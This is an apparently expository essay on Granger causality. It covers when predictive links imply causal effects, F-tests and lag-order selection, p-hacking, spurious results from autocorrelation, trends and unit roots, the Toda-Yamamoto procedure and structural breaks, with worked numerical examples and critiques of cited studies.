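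Jitter is also less helpful when the controller knows something the analyst doesn't. Suppose the Fed misses its intended money supply by a random amount with variance 1. Output now visibly responds to money, but a regression of output on money gives a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.5, because most of the variation in money still comes from the Fed's response to the hidden shock, s. To recover 0.5, the analyst would need to know s or which part of each change in money was a mistake.

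Expectations can also make one series useful for forecasting another. Suppose investors receive news nₜ, with variance 1, about a company's next dividend. The dividend is dₜ₊₁ = nₜ + wₜ₊₁, where w has variance 0.25, and the share price moves immediately with the news, so pₜ = nₜ. If the news and w are independent white noise, past dividends do not help to forecast dividends, but past prices cut the error variance from 1.25 to 0.25. G from price to dividend is ln 5, or 1.61, and G in the other direction is zero. The price forecasts the dividend because investors set the price according to the dividend they expect, not because the price drives the dividend. Someone who pushed the price up by buying shares would not change the dividend.

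This does not mean the future is affecting the past, because, as Hendry points out, expectations about the future necessarily rest on past information. The news comes before the dividend and is the common driver, but the data rarely include what investors knew and when.

### When a Granger test does carry causal meaning

White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, describe a system by the equations that generate each series, and say that x structurally causes y if changing x in those equations changes y. They show that, under a suitable form of conditional exogeneity, x Granger-causes y if and only if a corresponding form of structural causality holds. Conditional exogeneity means, roughly, that the past of x carries no information about the unrecorded causes of y, given the other recorded series.

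The gauge readings fail this condition because x contains the unrecorded rain. The Fed example fails because money depends on the unrecorded shock, and the share price fails because it reflects unrecorded news. The thermostat with jitter passes, since neither the jitter nor the temperature reading carries any information about the next draught. White and Pettenuzzo (2010) apply the same result to policy in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects the result to an extension of Pearl's framework and derives practical tests for direct causality from Granger tests.

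Given such results, inferring the effect of an intervention from a better forecast depends on the exogeneity condition. Data on x and y alone could not verify that condition for the two streams, because a system that satisfies it produces the same records. An analyst also has to know something about where the variation in x comes from.

Eichler and Didelez showed that missing Granger links can rule out effects of an intervention, provided the system includes enough series for their conditions on interventions to hold. If x does not Granger-cause y given all the other series, then setting x has no effect on y one step later. If no chain of Granger links leads from x to y, setting x has no effect on y at any later time. They call the links that do appear "potentially causal", because a causal reading also requires that it be possible to intervene on x and that the system include enough series.

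The perfect thermostat, which has an effect and no link, does not contradict this, because Eichler and Didelez assume that the series have a joint probability density at each step given the past. That assumption rules out one series being an exact function of another. Any independent jitter, however small, makes the assumption hold again and restores the link.

They also showed that one can sometimes calculate an effect correctly while a hidden driver distorts the individual Granger coefficients. Take three recorded series in which c affects b one step later, b affects a one step after that, and b also feeds back to c. Each effect has a coefficient of 0.5. A hidden white-noise series z affects b after one step and a after two, both with a coefficient of 1, and all the noise terms have the same variance as z. A regression of a on the past of the three recorded series gives

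aₜ = 1.0bₜ₋₁ − 0.25cₜ₋₂ + error

The coefficient on b is twice the true effect, and c appears to have a direct negative influence that does not exist. But these errors cancel in the estimated effect of c on a two steps later. The route through b contributes 1.0 × 0.5, and the spurious direct influence subtracts 0.25, leaving 0.25, which is the true value of 0.5 × 0.5. The errors cancel because z reaches c only through b, and the analyst has recorded b. This is a time-series version of Pearl's back-door criterion, a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for.

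That calculation fails if z is directly related to c. Suppose b no longer feeds back to c, z no longer affects b, and z has a correlation of 0.6 with c at the same step. The two-step-ahead forecast of a now rises by 0.85 for each unit of c, although the effect of setting c is still 0.25. Multiplying the coefficient from c to b by the coefficient from b to a still gives the correct effect. This method uses the front-door criterion, which requires the whole effect of c to pass through b. Eichler and Didelez's *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series* goes on to study sequences of interventions.

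### The dispute over calling it causality

Pearl and Mackenzie regard Granger causality as part of a wider mistake of defining causation in terms of probability. Pearl admits he made a similar mistake in the 1980s with Bayesian networks, which represent how some events change the probability of others. A chain in which A affects B and B affects C implies the same independence conditions as a fork in which B affects both A and C. Observational data on the three variables therefore cannot distinguish the chain from the fork, however much is collected, even though intervening to change A affects C only in the chain.

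Granger can partly reply by appealing to time order, since the fork is impossible if A always happens before B. His original definition also refers to all the information in the universe, which would include the rain in the hills, so the short stream would not count as a cause of the long one. The objection is much stronger against tests that use a chosen set of series. But the thermostat is a problem even for the original definition, because anyone who knows the temperature can work out the heater's output, so deleting the heater's history would remove no information.

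Granger wrote in 1980 that "controllability is a much deeper property than causality", and that a cause in his sense might be useless for controlling its effect. Buiter quotes this with approval in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1986). But the two argued about the reverse case, in which an effective policy instrument does not Granger-cause its target. Granger accepted that Buiter's examples were correct but called the framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". He objected that real governments control their instruments imperfectly, use different information from the public, and have uncertain models and goals.

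Buiter's answer was to add these complications to the model and show that the instrument still did not Granger-cause the target. But this result depends on timing. In the model, the instrument affects the target within the same period, as if the room equation were

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.5uₜ + eₜ

with uₜ = −1.8yₜ₋₁ + jₜ. Yesterday's jitter has already affected yesterday's temperature and does nothing further, so past values of u add nothing to the forecast. The effect shows up only as a correlation within one time step, which has no direction.

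Buiter says the results hold for any delay between the instrument and its effect. That appears to be wrong when the instrument has random errors of its own. In the thermostat with a one-step delay and a jitter variance of 1, u does Granger-cause y, with a G of 0.22. Granger's point about imperfect control therefore deserves more weight than Buiter gave it, and Buiter's conclusion that the tests are uninformative about policy effectiveness is too strong. The main practical warning still holds. For instance, a devaluation might raise prices even if the exchange rate does not Granger-cause the price level.

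Granger also suggested that only the unforecastable part of a government-controlled interest rate has any policy impact. Buiter called this a non sequitur, and the same-period thermostat supports that criticism. Without jitter, anyone who knows the thermostat's rule can forecast its output exactly from the previous temperature, yet it still cuts the variance of the temperature from 5.26 to 1.

Hendry defends Granger on different grounds, arguing that no account of causality delivers certainty. Even David Hume, who doubted that anyone could know necessary connections, argued that gold and silver from South America had caused inflation in Spain. Hendry also thinks the tests remain useful in policy analysis. To plan a policy more than one period ahead along a fixed path, the authorities need an instrument that affects the target and is not Granger-caused by it. A Granger test provides direct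 evidence on the second requirement, but checking the first requires knowing what happens when someone changes the instrument.

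## The F-test and the choice of lag order

The F-test checks whether including past values of x reduces the errors in forecasting y by more than chance would. The result depends on how many past values the analyst includes, and the definition of Granger causality does not specify that number.

### From residuals to F

Suppose an analyst has N observations of two series and chooses a lag order of p. The first p observations lack a complete past, which leaves N − p values of y to forecast. The analyst fits the restricted and full models to these same values and adds up the squared residuals of each, giving RSSᵣ for the restricted model and RSS_f for the full one. Then

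F = [(RSSᵣ − RSS_f) / p] / [RSS_f / (N − 3p − 1)]

The numerator of F is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient. The denominator is the remaining squared error per degree of freedom, where the degrees of freedom are the number of observations used in the fit minus the number of estimated coefficients. The full model has a constant, p coefficients on past y and p on past x, so it has N − p − (2p + 1) = N − 3p − 1 degrees of freedom. If past x does not help predict y, F is usually near 1. The p-value comes from an F distribution with p and N − 3p − 1 degrees of freedom.

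Suppose there are 100 observations and one lag, and the squared residuals add up to 200 in the restricted model and 190 in the full one. F is then 10 / (190/96), or 5.05, and the p-value is 0.027.

The partial R² in this example is 10/200, or 0.05. Dividing the top and bottom of F by RSSᵣ shows how the two are related:

F = (R² / p) / [(1 − R²) / (N − 3p − 1)]

Solving for the partial R² gives

partial R² = pF / (pF + N − 3p − 1)

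Readers can use this formula to calculate the size of an improvement from a published F, lag order and sample size. This is useful for long series. With 10,000 observations and one lag, an F of 3.84 is just significant at the 5% level, but the partial R² is only 0.0004.

The same partial R² can also be significant at one lag order and far from significant at another. The table uses a partial R² of 0.05 and 100 observations throughout.

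| Lag order | Degrees of freedom | F | p-value | Partial R² needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 96 | 5.05 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 2 and 93 | 2.45 | 0.092 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 4 and 87 | 1.14 | 0.34 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 8 and 75 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.180 |

Four lags of an unrelated series would remove about 4% of the leftover variance by chance, so a 5% reduction with four lags is unremarkable. The same reduction with one lag is less likely to occur by chance.

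The F distribution is only an approximation when the models contain past values of y. Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, simulated series with no link between them and found that a nominal 5% test gave false positives 7.2% of the time with 30 observations and 5.9% with 120. Those rates are tolerable, but strongly persistent series can produce much higher ones.

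### Too few lags and too many

If the lag order is too short, x can stand in for the part of y's own past that the model leaves out. Suppose y depends on its own value two steps earlier, and x is a noisy echo of y:

yₜ = 0.6yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

xₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

where ε and v are independent white noise with variance 1. Here x has no effect on y. But with one lag, the restricted model contains only yₜ₋₁, which is useless, and its error variance is 1.56. The full model adds xₜ₋₁, which is yₜ₋₂ plus noise, and the error variance falls to 1.22. The partial R² is 0.22, which with 100 observations would give an F of about 27. An analyst would conclude that x Granger-causes y, when x is merely reporting what y did two steps ago. With two lags, the restricted model includes yₜ₋₂ and the link disappears.

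Using too few lags can also hide a real link. If x is white noise and affects y only after five steps, a test with four lags cannot detect the effect.

Adding more lags avoids both problems but makes the test less likely to detect a real link. Suppose only the previous value of x matters, the true partial R² is 0.05, and there are 100 observations. A test at the 5% level then has about a 62% chance of detecting the link with one lag, 38% with four and 26% with eight. The user guide for EViews, a statistics program, nevertheless recommends more lags rather than fewer, because Granger's idea concerns all past information. It suggests covering the longest delay over which one series could plausibly help predict the other. That seems sensible for a long series, but with 40 observations and eight lags, the full model has only 15 residual degrees of freedom.

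Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, point out that irrelevant lags alone should not cause false positives, because the F-test already requires a larger improvement when there are more of them (the last column of the table). False positives in a test with too many lags must have another cause, such as a poor approximation in a small sample or the way the analyst chose the lag order. People often attribute them to the extra lags themselves, and *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing the lag order from the data.

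### Choosing the lag order from the data

The usual method is to fit models with several lag orders and pick the one with the lowest value of an information criterion, a score that combines lack of fit with a penalty for extra coefficients. *grangersearch* (2026), which describes a package for the programming language R, gives the two most common:

AIC(p) = log|Σₚ| + 2pK²/T

BIC(p) = log|Σₚ| + pK² log(T)/T

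AIC is the Akaike information criterion and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. K is the number of series, T is the sample size, and |Σₚ| measures the size of the residuals from forecasting all the series together. For two series with uncorrelated residuals, |Σₚ| is the product of the two residual variances.

With two series and T = 100, an extra lag adds four coefficients, two in each equation. It lowers AIC if it reduces log|Σₚ| by more than 0.08, but lowers BIC only if the reduction is more than 0.18. By the usual large-sample approximation, a useless extra lag would pass the AIC threshold about 9% of the time and the BIC threshold about 0.1% of the time. The AIC rate does not fall with more data. Bruns and Stern (2015), in *Meta-Granger Causality Testing*, note that BIC eventually selects the correct lag order as the sample grows, while AIC always has some chance of selecting too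 many lags.

BIC penalises extra coefficients more heavily than AIC does, which can make its chosen lag order much too short in a finite sample. In *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues simulated series of 1,000 points in which x affected y after a single delay of between 7 and 21 steps. With the least noise, AIC's lag order was off by 0.4 steps on average and BIC's by 10.8. With the most noise, the average errors were 9.7 steps for AIC and 12.6 for BIC. To reach a delay of 14 steps, a model with the same lag order for x and y must include 28 coefficients, most of them useless, and at this sample size BIC penalises each one about three and a half times as heavily as AIC.

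Both criteria also measure the model's overall fit, which is slightly different from whether x helps predict y. If y has a long memory of its own and x acts quickly, an analyst can give them separate lag orders. With 100 observations, eight lags of y and one of x, the test has 1 and 82 degrees of freedom, and a partial R² of 0.05 has a p-value of 0.041. With eight lags of both series, the same partial R² has a p-value of 0.86. The eight lags of y still guard against x standing in for y's past, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate seven more coefficients for older values of x.

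Sylvester and colleagues used a version of this approach, keeping 21 lags of y in every model and removing lags of x one at a time, starting with the oldest, until removing one made the fit significantly worse. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery* describes a search in the other direction, which adds lags until the last one added is not significant. This takes less computation, but it can stop too soon. If x acts after one step and again after five, the search may stop at lag 2 and miss the later effect.

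Another option is to report the test at every reasonable lag order, as *grangersearch* allows. A link that remains significant throughout is more convincing than one that appears at a single lag order. But a link that loses significance at some lag orders may still be real, since a small effect can easily be significant with one lag and not with eight. Reporting the partial R² alongside each p-value helps to show whether the improvement vanishes once the model includes enough of y's own past, or stays the same size while the test loses power.

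### Searching until something is significant

Trying several lag orders and reporting only the best result, rather than all of them, raises the chance of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Tests with one to five lags are not independent, because each includes all the lags in the one before, so the probability is lower. It is about 12% for two unrelated white-noise series in a large sample, and about 22% if the analyst tries all five lag orders in both directions.

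Sylvester and colleagues' search used a strict 1% threshold at each step, but over 21 steps the cumulative chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. The rate in their simulations was very close to this. Each experiment had 432 pairs of series, of which 72 had a real link. With the least noise, the search found all 72 real links and about 69 false ones, so nearly half the links it found were false. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.24% at each step.

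They also propose choosing the lag order with the smallest Granger p-value. In noisy data, this estimated the delay much better than AIC or BIC, with an average error of 2.2 steps at the highest noise level, but they measured this only on pairs that really were linked. They say correcting for multiple tests is unnecessary because it would not change which p-value is smallest. That is true for choosing a lag order, but it doesn't make the smallest p-value a valid test of whether a link exists, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't predictably control false positives.

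Bruns and Stern found that information criteria can create a milder version of the same problem. They generated 10,000 pairs of series at each of 11 lengths between 30 and 55 observations, typical of annual economic data. In each pair, x affected y through three lags and y did not affect x. They chose between one and five lags by AIC and then tested both directions. In the direction with no effect, p-values tended to be smaller when the chosen lag order was longer. Too many of these tests were significant even with the correct lag order of three.

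Two things probably contribute to this. AIC selects a long lag order in the samples where the extra lags fit well by chance, and the Granger test then uses the same data. Bruns and Stern also used a chi-squared version of the test, which is accurate only in large samples. In an ordinary two-variable test with 30 observations, using the chi-squared distribution instead of the F distribution raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7% with two lags and 9% with four.

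They then simulated researchers who wanted to find that y causes x. These researchers ran the test with both AIC and BIC and kept the more significant result, and some of them kept trying new samples until they got a p-value below 0.05. A literature made up entirely of such results would look like strong evidence for a link that did not exist.

To detect this, Bruns and Stern looked at how significance varies with sample size across studies, adjusting for each study's lag order. Evidence for a real link should get stronger as degrees of freedom increase, whereas results found by searching need only just clear the significance threshold at any sample size. In the many studies of energy use and economic output, they found more significant results than chance would explain, but overfitting accounted for the excess, and they found no evidence of a genuine link in their sample. The later version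 of the paper, *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, relates this to p-hacking, the selection of estimates for publication because they are significant.

The long dispute over money and income shows why economists search over lags anyway. Sylvester and colleagues cite the 1985 published version of Batten and Thornton's *Lag-Length Selection and Tests of Granger Causality Between Money and Income* (1983) for the view that robust testing often requires a search of the possible lag orders. *Money and the business cycle* used lag orders of 4 and 8 and found that money growth Granger-causes output growth. Money accounted for 22% of the forecast error variance of output, compared with between 0.3% and 7% in three earlier studies. The paper attributes the earlier results to omitted variables and unsuitable lag lengths. Longer lags may well be right for money, which could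 take a year or more to affect output. But the paper's four models also differed in which variables they included, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to lags. A reader would also want to know how many specifications did not show Granger causality from money to output.

### Testing on data held back

One safeguard against searching over lag orders is to test on held-back data, as Granger preferred. *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980) applied this test to advertising and consumer spending, where causation could easily run both ways. Advertising may lead people to spend more, but firms also often set advertising budgets as a share of sales.

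They had 80 quarters of US data, from 1956 to 1975, and kept the last 20 for testing. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Model each series from its own past and keep the residuals.
2. Correlate the two sets of residuals at different lags, for a first indication of direction.
3. Fit a model that relates the residuals to each other.
4. Use it to build a forecasting model for the original series.
5. Forecast each held-back quarter from the data before it, with and without the other series, and compare the errors.

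The table shows how much the squared forecast error changed when they added the other series.

| Forecast | Series added | Change in the 60 fitted quarters | Change in the 20 held-back quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Past consumption | −8% | −26% |
| Consumption | Advertising one quarter earlier | −2% | −5% |
| Residuals of consumption | Residuals of advertising three to five quarters earlier | −13% | +11% |

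The last row is an example of overfitting. Including three lags of advertising improved the fit most in the quarters used to estimate the model, but made the forecasts for later quarters worse.

To test whether an improvement was significant, Ashley and colleagues could not simply compare the two mean squared errors as if they were independent, because both models tend to miss in the same quarters. They used the fact that, if eᵣ and e_f are the errors of the restricted and full models in one quarter,

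eᵣ² − e_f² = (eᵣ − e_f)(eᵣ + e_f)

They regressed the difference between the two models' errors on a constant and on the sum of the errors minus its mean. When both models' errors are positive on average, as they were for advertising, a positive constant means that the full model has a smaller average error, and a positive slope means that its errors vary less. Both coefficients were positive. The F statistic was 1.86 with 2 and 18 degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of 0.184. They halved this because only positive coefficients count as an improvement, and reported significance at just under the 9.2% level. They kept the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption because the full model's errors for consumption, though slightly less variable, were further from zero on average.

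This is fairly weak evidence that consumption drives advertising, and Ashley and colleagues called it "hardly overwhelming". The residuals of the two series were also correlated at 0.50 within the same quarter, which could reflect an effect of advertising on spending that fades within weeks.

A 26% cut in squared error would be a large effect in most fields, but 20 quarters were too few to establish it at the 5% level. Ashley and Tsang report that establishing a 20% cut typically takes 80 to 100 held-back observations, even with well-behaved data. They also compared the tests on simulated series with a real link, and the table gives the share of simulations in which each test detected it.

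| Observations | F-test on all the data | Test on held-back data | Cross-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77% | 26% (5 held back) | 43% |
| 60 | 94% | 50% (10 held back) | 73% |
| 120 | Nearly 100% | 83% (20 held back), 93% (40 held back) | 98% |

Their proposed compromise, the cross-sample test, splits the series in two at every feasible point, uses each part to predict the other, and calculates an F-like statistic for each split. The test statistic is the 75th percentile of these values. This uses all the data and avoids having to choose one split, a choice that can greatly affect the result. In one of their examples, for Japan's exchange rate and its interest-rate gap with the US, holding back the last five quarters gave a p-value of 0.005, whereas holding back the last 40 gave 0.62. The cross-sample test gave 0.315. They re-examined seven exchange-rate links that earlier work had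 found significant, and only two had cross-sample p-values below 0.05.

Inoue and Kilian argue that a failure on held-back data does not discredit a significant F-test. The held-back test uses less information, so it will miss many real links that the F-test detects. It also doesn't prevent data mining, because a researcher can change the model after a disappointing result and run the comparison again. They conclude that tests on the full sample will typically be more credible. In the published version (2005), they also argue that data mining is not a plausible explanation for why full-sample tests find predictability more often.

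Their point about searching applies to the advertising study itself. Ashley and colleagues describe the held-back quarters as a test track for the final step, but they had already used them to judge two intermediate models, including the one in the last row of the first table. Held-back data protect against the effects of searching if the analyst fixes the models and the split beforehand and uses the held-back data only once. With a short series, it is often better to use all the data and correct for the search directly. To do this, the analyst can simulate many pairs of series in which x has no influence on y, run the same lag search on each pair, and count how often the search produces a p-value at least as small as the one from the real data.

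## Autocorrelation, trends and breaks

Simulating unrelated series gives a reliable p-value only if the simulated series behave like the real ones. Real series are often persistent, and they often drift over time or change abruptly. Each of these can produce a large F statistic between unrelated series for a different reason, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Autocorrelation left in the residuals

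The F-test assumes that the errors of the full model are independent of one another. This assumption can hold even when a series is persistent, because both models include lags of y to absorb its persistence. If the lags don't absorb all of it, the errors are correlated over time and the assumption fails.

Take the series yₜ = 0.6yₜ₋₂ + εₜ from the last section, but now let x be unrelated to it:

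xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

A model with one lag misses all the persistence in y, so its residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.6 at lag 2, 0.36 at lag 4 and so on. The true coefficient on x is zero. But the estimate of that coefficient varies more from sample to sample than the F-test assumes. In a long series, its variance is too large by a factor of

1 + 2(r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …)

where rₖ and sₖ are the autocorrelations at lag k of the residuals and of x. Here the factor is 2.9, and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 25% of the time. More data would not help, because the factor stays the same. Adding a second lag of y would make the residuals white noise and bring the rate back to 5%. The rate would also be 5% if x were white noise, since every product in the formula would then be zero.

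The same arithmetic applies to ordinary correlations, where there are no lags to absorb anything. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, give a formula for two independent first-order autoregressions with coefficients φ and φ*. The variance of their sample correlation is roughly that of a correlation between white-noise series with only

T(1 − φφ*) / (1 + φφ*)

observations. This is the effective sample size. With 50 points and both coefficients at 0.9, it is 50 × 0.19/1.81, or about 5. The correlation between two such series has a standard deviation of about 0.44, but the usual test treats anything beyond 0.28 as significant, so about half of all unrelated pairs would pass. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (2001), in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found that such false relationships occur whatever the sample size. This makes sense, because the effective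 sample size is a fixed fraction of the actual one.

Autocorrelation affects a Granger test on the same 50 points much less, because one lag of y absorbs all the persistence and the test loses little information. Autocorrelation in the raw series alone is therefore not a good reason to discount a Granger result. The relevant check is whether the residuals are autocorrelated.

Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, found that in practice the lags often leave some autocorrelation. They took brain scans from different people, so that the series could not have influenced each other, and applied the filtering usual in neuroscience, which removes unwanted frequencies but makes each value depend on many earlier ones. They then ran 1,000 Granger tests at the 5% level on series of 800 points.

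| Lag order | False positives, chi-squared test | The same after prewhitening | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the data, around 18 | 16.9% | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 83.3% | 6.5% |

Much of the 66% comes from the chi-squared test itself rather than from autocorrelation. The test ignores how many coefficients the model has to estimate, so with 100 lags and 800 points it would give a false positive about half the time even for white noise. With 18 lags, that rate is only about 6.5%, so most of the excess in the first row probably comes from the persistence of the filtered series. Cliff and colleagues' most extreme rates, close to 100%, are for chi-squared tests between groups of several series.

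Their correction breaks the Granger measure into one partial correlation for each lag of x. For each lag, it calculates an effective sample size from the autocorrelations of the two sets of residuals, then subtracts the number of variables already in the model. The test compares the result with a distribution with these reduced degrees of freedom. It can fail when the model has many lags and the series are short, because the effective sample size may approach zero. In their simulations of filtered series, the ordinary tests also became accurate, but only with around 100,000 observations.

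The correction can also make a test more sensitive. When one series has positive autocorrelation and the other has negative autocorrelation, the effective sample size exceeds the actual number of points. In one simulation, with coefficients of 0.3 and −0.8, 512 points gave an effective sample size of about 835. The uncorrected chi-squared test detected a weak same-step link between the series 4.9% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the corrected test.

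Prewhitening, the third column of the table, means fitting a model to one series and using it to filter both before the test. It is supposed to remove autocorrelation, but here it made the results much worse. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, is more optimistic about correcting for autocorrelation. He argues that a conscientious researcher would notice the autocorrelated residuals and re-estimate with a correction, and in his simulations the rejection rates were then very close to the true values. Both results can hold if a simple correction can capture the autocorrelation in McCallum's random walks and strongly autoregressive series but not in heavily filtered signals. Either way, an analyst should check the residuals both before and after the correction.

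### Random walks and trends

A random walk is an extreme case of persistence. Each value equals the previous one plus a random shock, so the effect of a shock never fades. Econometricians call the coefficient of exactly 1 on the previous value a unit root. Granger and Newbold generated 100 pairs of independent 50-point random walks and regressed one on the other in each pair, without lags. The relationship was significant at the usual 5% level in about three quarters of the pairs. They estimated that a t-statistic would have to exceed 11.2, rather than the usual 2, to be significant. When they regressed one random walk on five unrelated ones, 96% of the regressions were significant by the usual test.

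A Granger regression includes the last value of y, which avoids the worst of this problem, but not all of it. *On spurious Granger causality* (Maekawa and He, 2001) showed that the F-test often finds links between independent series when one or both are non-stationary. One reason is that estimates of the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ tend to fall below its true value of 1, and the wandering level of x can partly correct the error. According to *Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes*, the F-statistic for two independent series has a non-standard distribution when both have unit roots, and grows without limit as the sample grows when one has a unit root and the other fluctuates around a fixed trend.

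Two fixed trends can also create a link. Suppose x and y both rise by 1 per step, with independent white noise of variance 1 around the trend:

xₜ = t + ηₜ

yₜ = t + εₜ

Forecasting the next y requires an estimate of the trend's current level, and yₜ₋₁ is a noisy measure of it. The restricted model, which uses only yₜ₋₁, has an error variance of about 2. Since xₜ₋₁ is a second noisy measure of the trend, averaging the two reduces the error variance to about 1.5. The partial R² is 0.25, which gives an F of about 32 with 100 observations. The same happens when forecasting x, so the test indicates strong feedback between two unrelated series. Including time t in both models reduces both error variances to 1 and removes the apparent link.

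That remedy assumes that the trend is a straight line. Polynomial detrending instead fits a smooth curve to each series and analyses what is left. But a random walk has no fixed curve to find. Removing the best straight line from a random walk of 1,000 steps of size 1 leaves residuals that still wander, with a standard deviation of about 8. Subtracting a fitted curve can also remove a slow but real effect of x on y. And because the analyst fits the curve to the whole record, the detrended value at time t depends on later data, which a forecaster at that time would not have had.

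In *ASRI*, Farzulla and Maksakov (2026) give an example of how much results can depend on detrending. ASRI is an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, built from four components. They fitted a model that sorted days into low-risk, moderate and crisis regimes. After they removed a linear trend from one component, three of the four crises in the data no longer fell in the highest-risk regime, and the spread between regime averages shrank from about 16 points to 6. The drift may have created the apparent regimes, or detrending may have removed a real rise in risk, and it is hard to tell which from only four crises.

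Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous step. It turns a random walk into white noise, and in Granger and Newbold's simulations it reduced the false-positive rate to between 2% and 10%. If the series is a fixed trend plus white noise, differencing also subtracts the previous step's noise, so the changes have an autocorrelation of −0.5 at lag 1. The model then needs extra lags to account for the autocorrelation that differencing introduced.

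Differencing can also hide a real link. The Nobel Prize's *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series* explains that models of changes give less information about how series move together in the long run. Exchange rates and relative prices can each drift, but economic theory predicts that they will not drift far apart. Granger called series cointegrated if each is non-stationary but some combination of them is stationary.

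Suppose x is a random walk and y closes 2.5% of the gap between them at each step:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − 0.025(yₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁) + εₜ

All the noise has variance 1. The gap accounts for about 2.5% of the variance of the next change in y, but the latest change in x accounts for only about 0.06%. An analyst who differences both series and uses one lag would therefore miss nearly all the link. Granger and Newbold recommended building models with both levels and changes and interpreting them together, which would at least reveal the discrepancy.

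### The Toda-Yamamoto procedure

One could avoid the choice by testing the undifferenced series with a method that allows for unit roots. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, called their results for the ordinary test on undifferenced data "not encouraging", since its validity depends on information about the unit roots that analysts rarely have. Toda and Yamamoto proposed a way round this in 1995. Giles (2011), in *Testing for Granger Causality*, sets out the steps:

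1. Find how many times each series needs differencing to become stationary, and call the largest number m. Giles suggests using one test that presumes a unit root and another that presumes stationarity.
2. Regress each undifferenced series on p lags of every series, choosing p with an information criterion.
3. Check the residuals for autocorrelation, and increase p until it is gone.
4. Add m more lags of every series and fit the model again.
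5. Test whether the first p coefficients on x are zero, leaving the m extra ones out of the test. Use the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.
6. Compare the result with a test for cointegration. Cointegrated series must have a Granger link in at least one direction, so finding none suggests that something is wrong, perhaps too small a sample.

Giles applied this to monthly prices of Arabica and Robusta coffee, after dropping the early part of the record because prices seemed to shift in 1975. Both series needed differencing once, so m was 1. The information criteria suggested three lags, but the residuals were autocorrelated until he used six, so he fitted seven lags and tested only the first six. He found evidence that past Arabica prices helped to forecast Robusta prices, significant at the 10% level and very nearly at the 5% level, but no significant evidence of the reverse.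 The series also appeared to be cointegrated, which is consistent with a one-way link.

The extra lag works because one can rewrite the terms in x. With p = 1 and m = 1,

β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ = β₁(xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂) + (β₁ + β₂)xₜ₋₂

Testing whether β₁ is zero therefore tests the coefficient on the change in x, which is stationary even if x is not. The extra lag keeps the non-stationary part out of the test.

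However, the Toda-Yamamoto test can miss links that the standard test detects. Estima's *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test*, by the econometrician Thomas Doan, gives an example in which y closes 2.5% of its gap with x. In simulations with 500 observations, the Toda-Yamamoto test detected the link only about 10% of the time, compared with 80% for the standard test. The level of x influences y, and the untested lag of x, which is almost equal to the tested one, can account for most of that influence.

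Doan calls the procedure fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong, since the procedure still has the correct false-positive rate in large samples and would find this link with enough data. But it would need about 12,500 observations to find it 80% of the time, so a non-significant result means little when the series may be cointegrated and one adjusts slowly to the other.

Later versions of the surplus-lag method reduce some of its drawbacks. *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs* (2023) adds the extra lags only to the series being tested as a cause, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate when there are many series. *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* (Bauer and Maynard, 2010) extends the method to series that nearly have a unit root and to some unmodelled breaks.

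### Breaks and changing variance

All of these methods assume that the same rules govern the whole record. Suppose x and y are independent white noise with variance 1, and something raises both means by 2 halfway through. Each series then gives a noisy indication of whether the shift has happened. With one lag, the restricted model for y has an error variance of about 1.5, and adding x reduces it to 1.33. With 200 observations, F is about 24 in both directions, although neither series helps forecast the other within either half.

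The link can also look one-way. If the noise in x has a variance of only 0.25, x tracks the regime more closely than y does. The partial R² is then 0.22 from x to y and 0.07 from y to x. With 50 observations, the F statistic is 13.1 from x to y and 3.7 from y to x (p = 0.06 for the latter). An analyst would probably conclude that x drives y. If y were the less noisy series, the same regime change would make y appear to drive x.

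Changes like this are common in training. For example, the largest K2 model's loss jumped when the second phase of training began, and other metrics could easily have shifted at the same moment. (A published set of Granger tests on a GPT-2 run also spans a switch of data.)

Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, proved that for independent series whose trends or means shift, the F statistic grows with the sample size, even if the shifts occur at different times. In their simulations of trends that change slope, the false-positive rate was 99% with only 50 observations. They report 93% after differencing both series, but the rate should be about 7% with the parameters they list, which imply differenced series with means of at most 0.07 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. Their regressions also omit the constant, so x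 can stand in for it whenever the series have nonzero means. The proof shows that differencing does not always prevent false positives, but I would not rely on the 93% figure.

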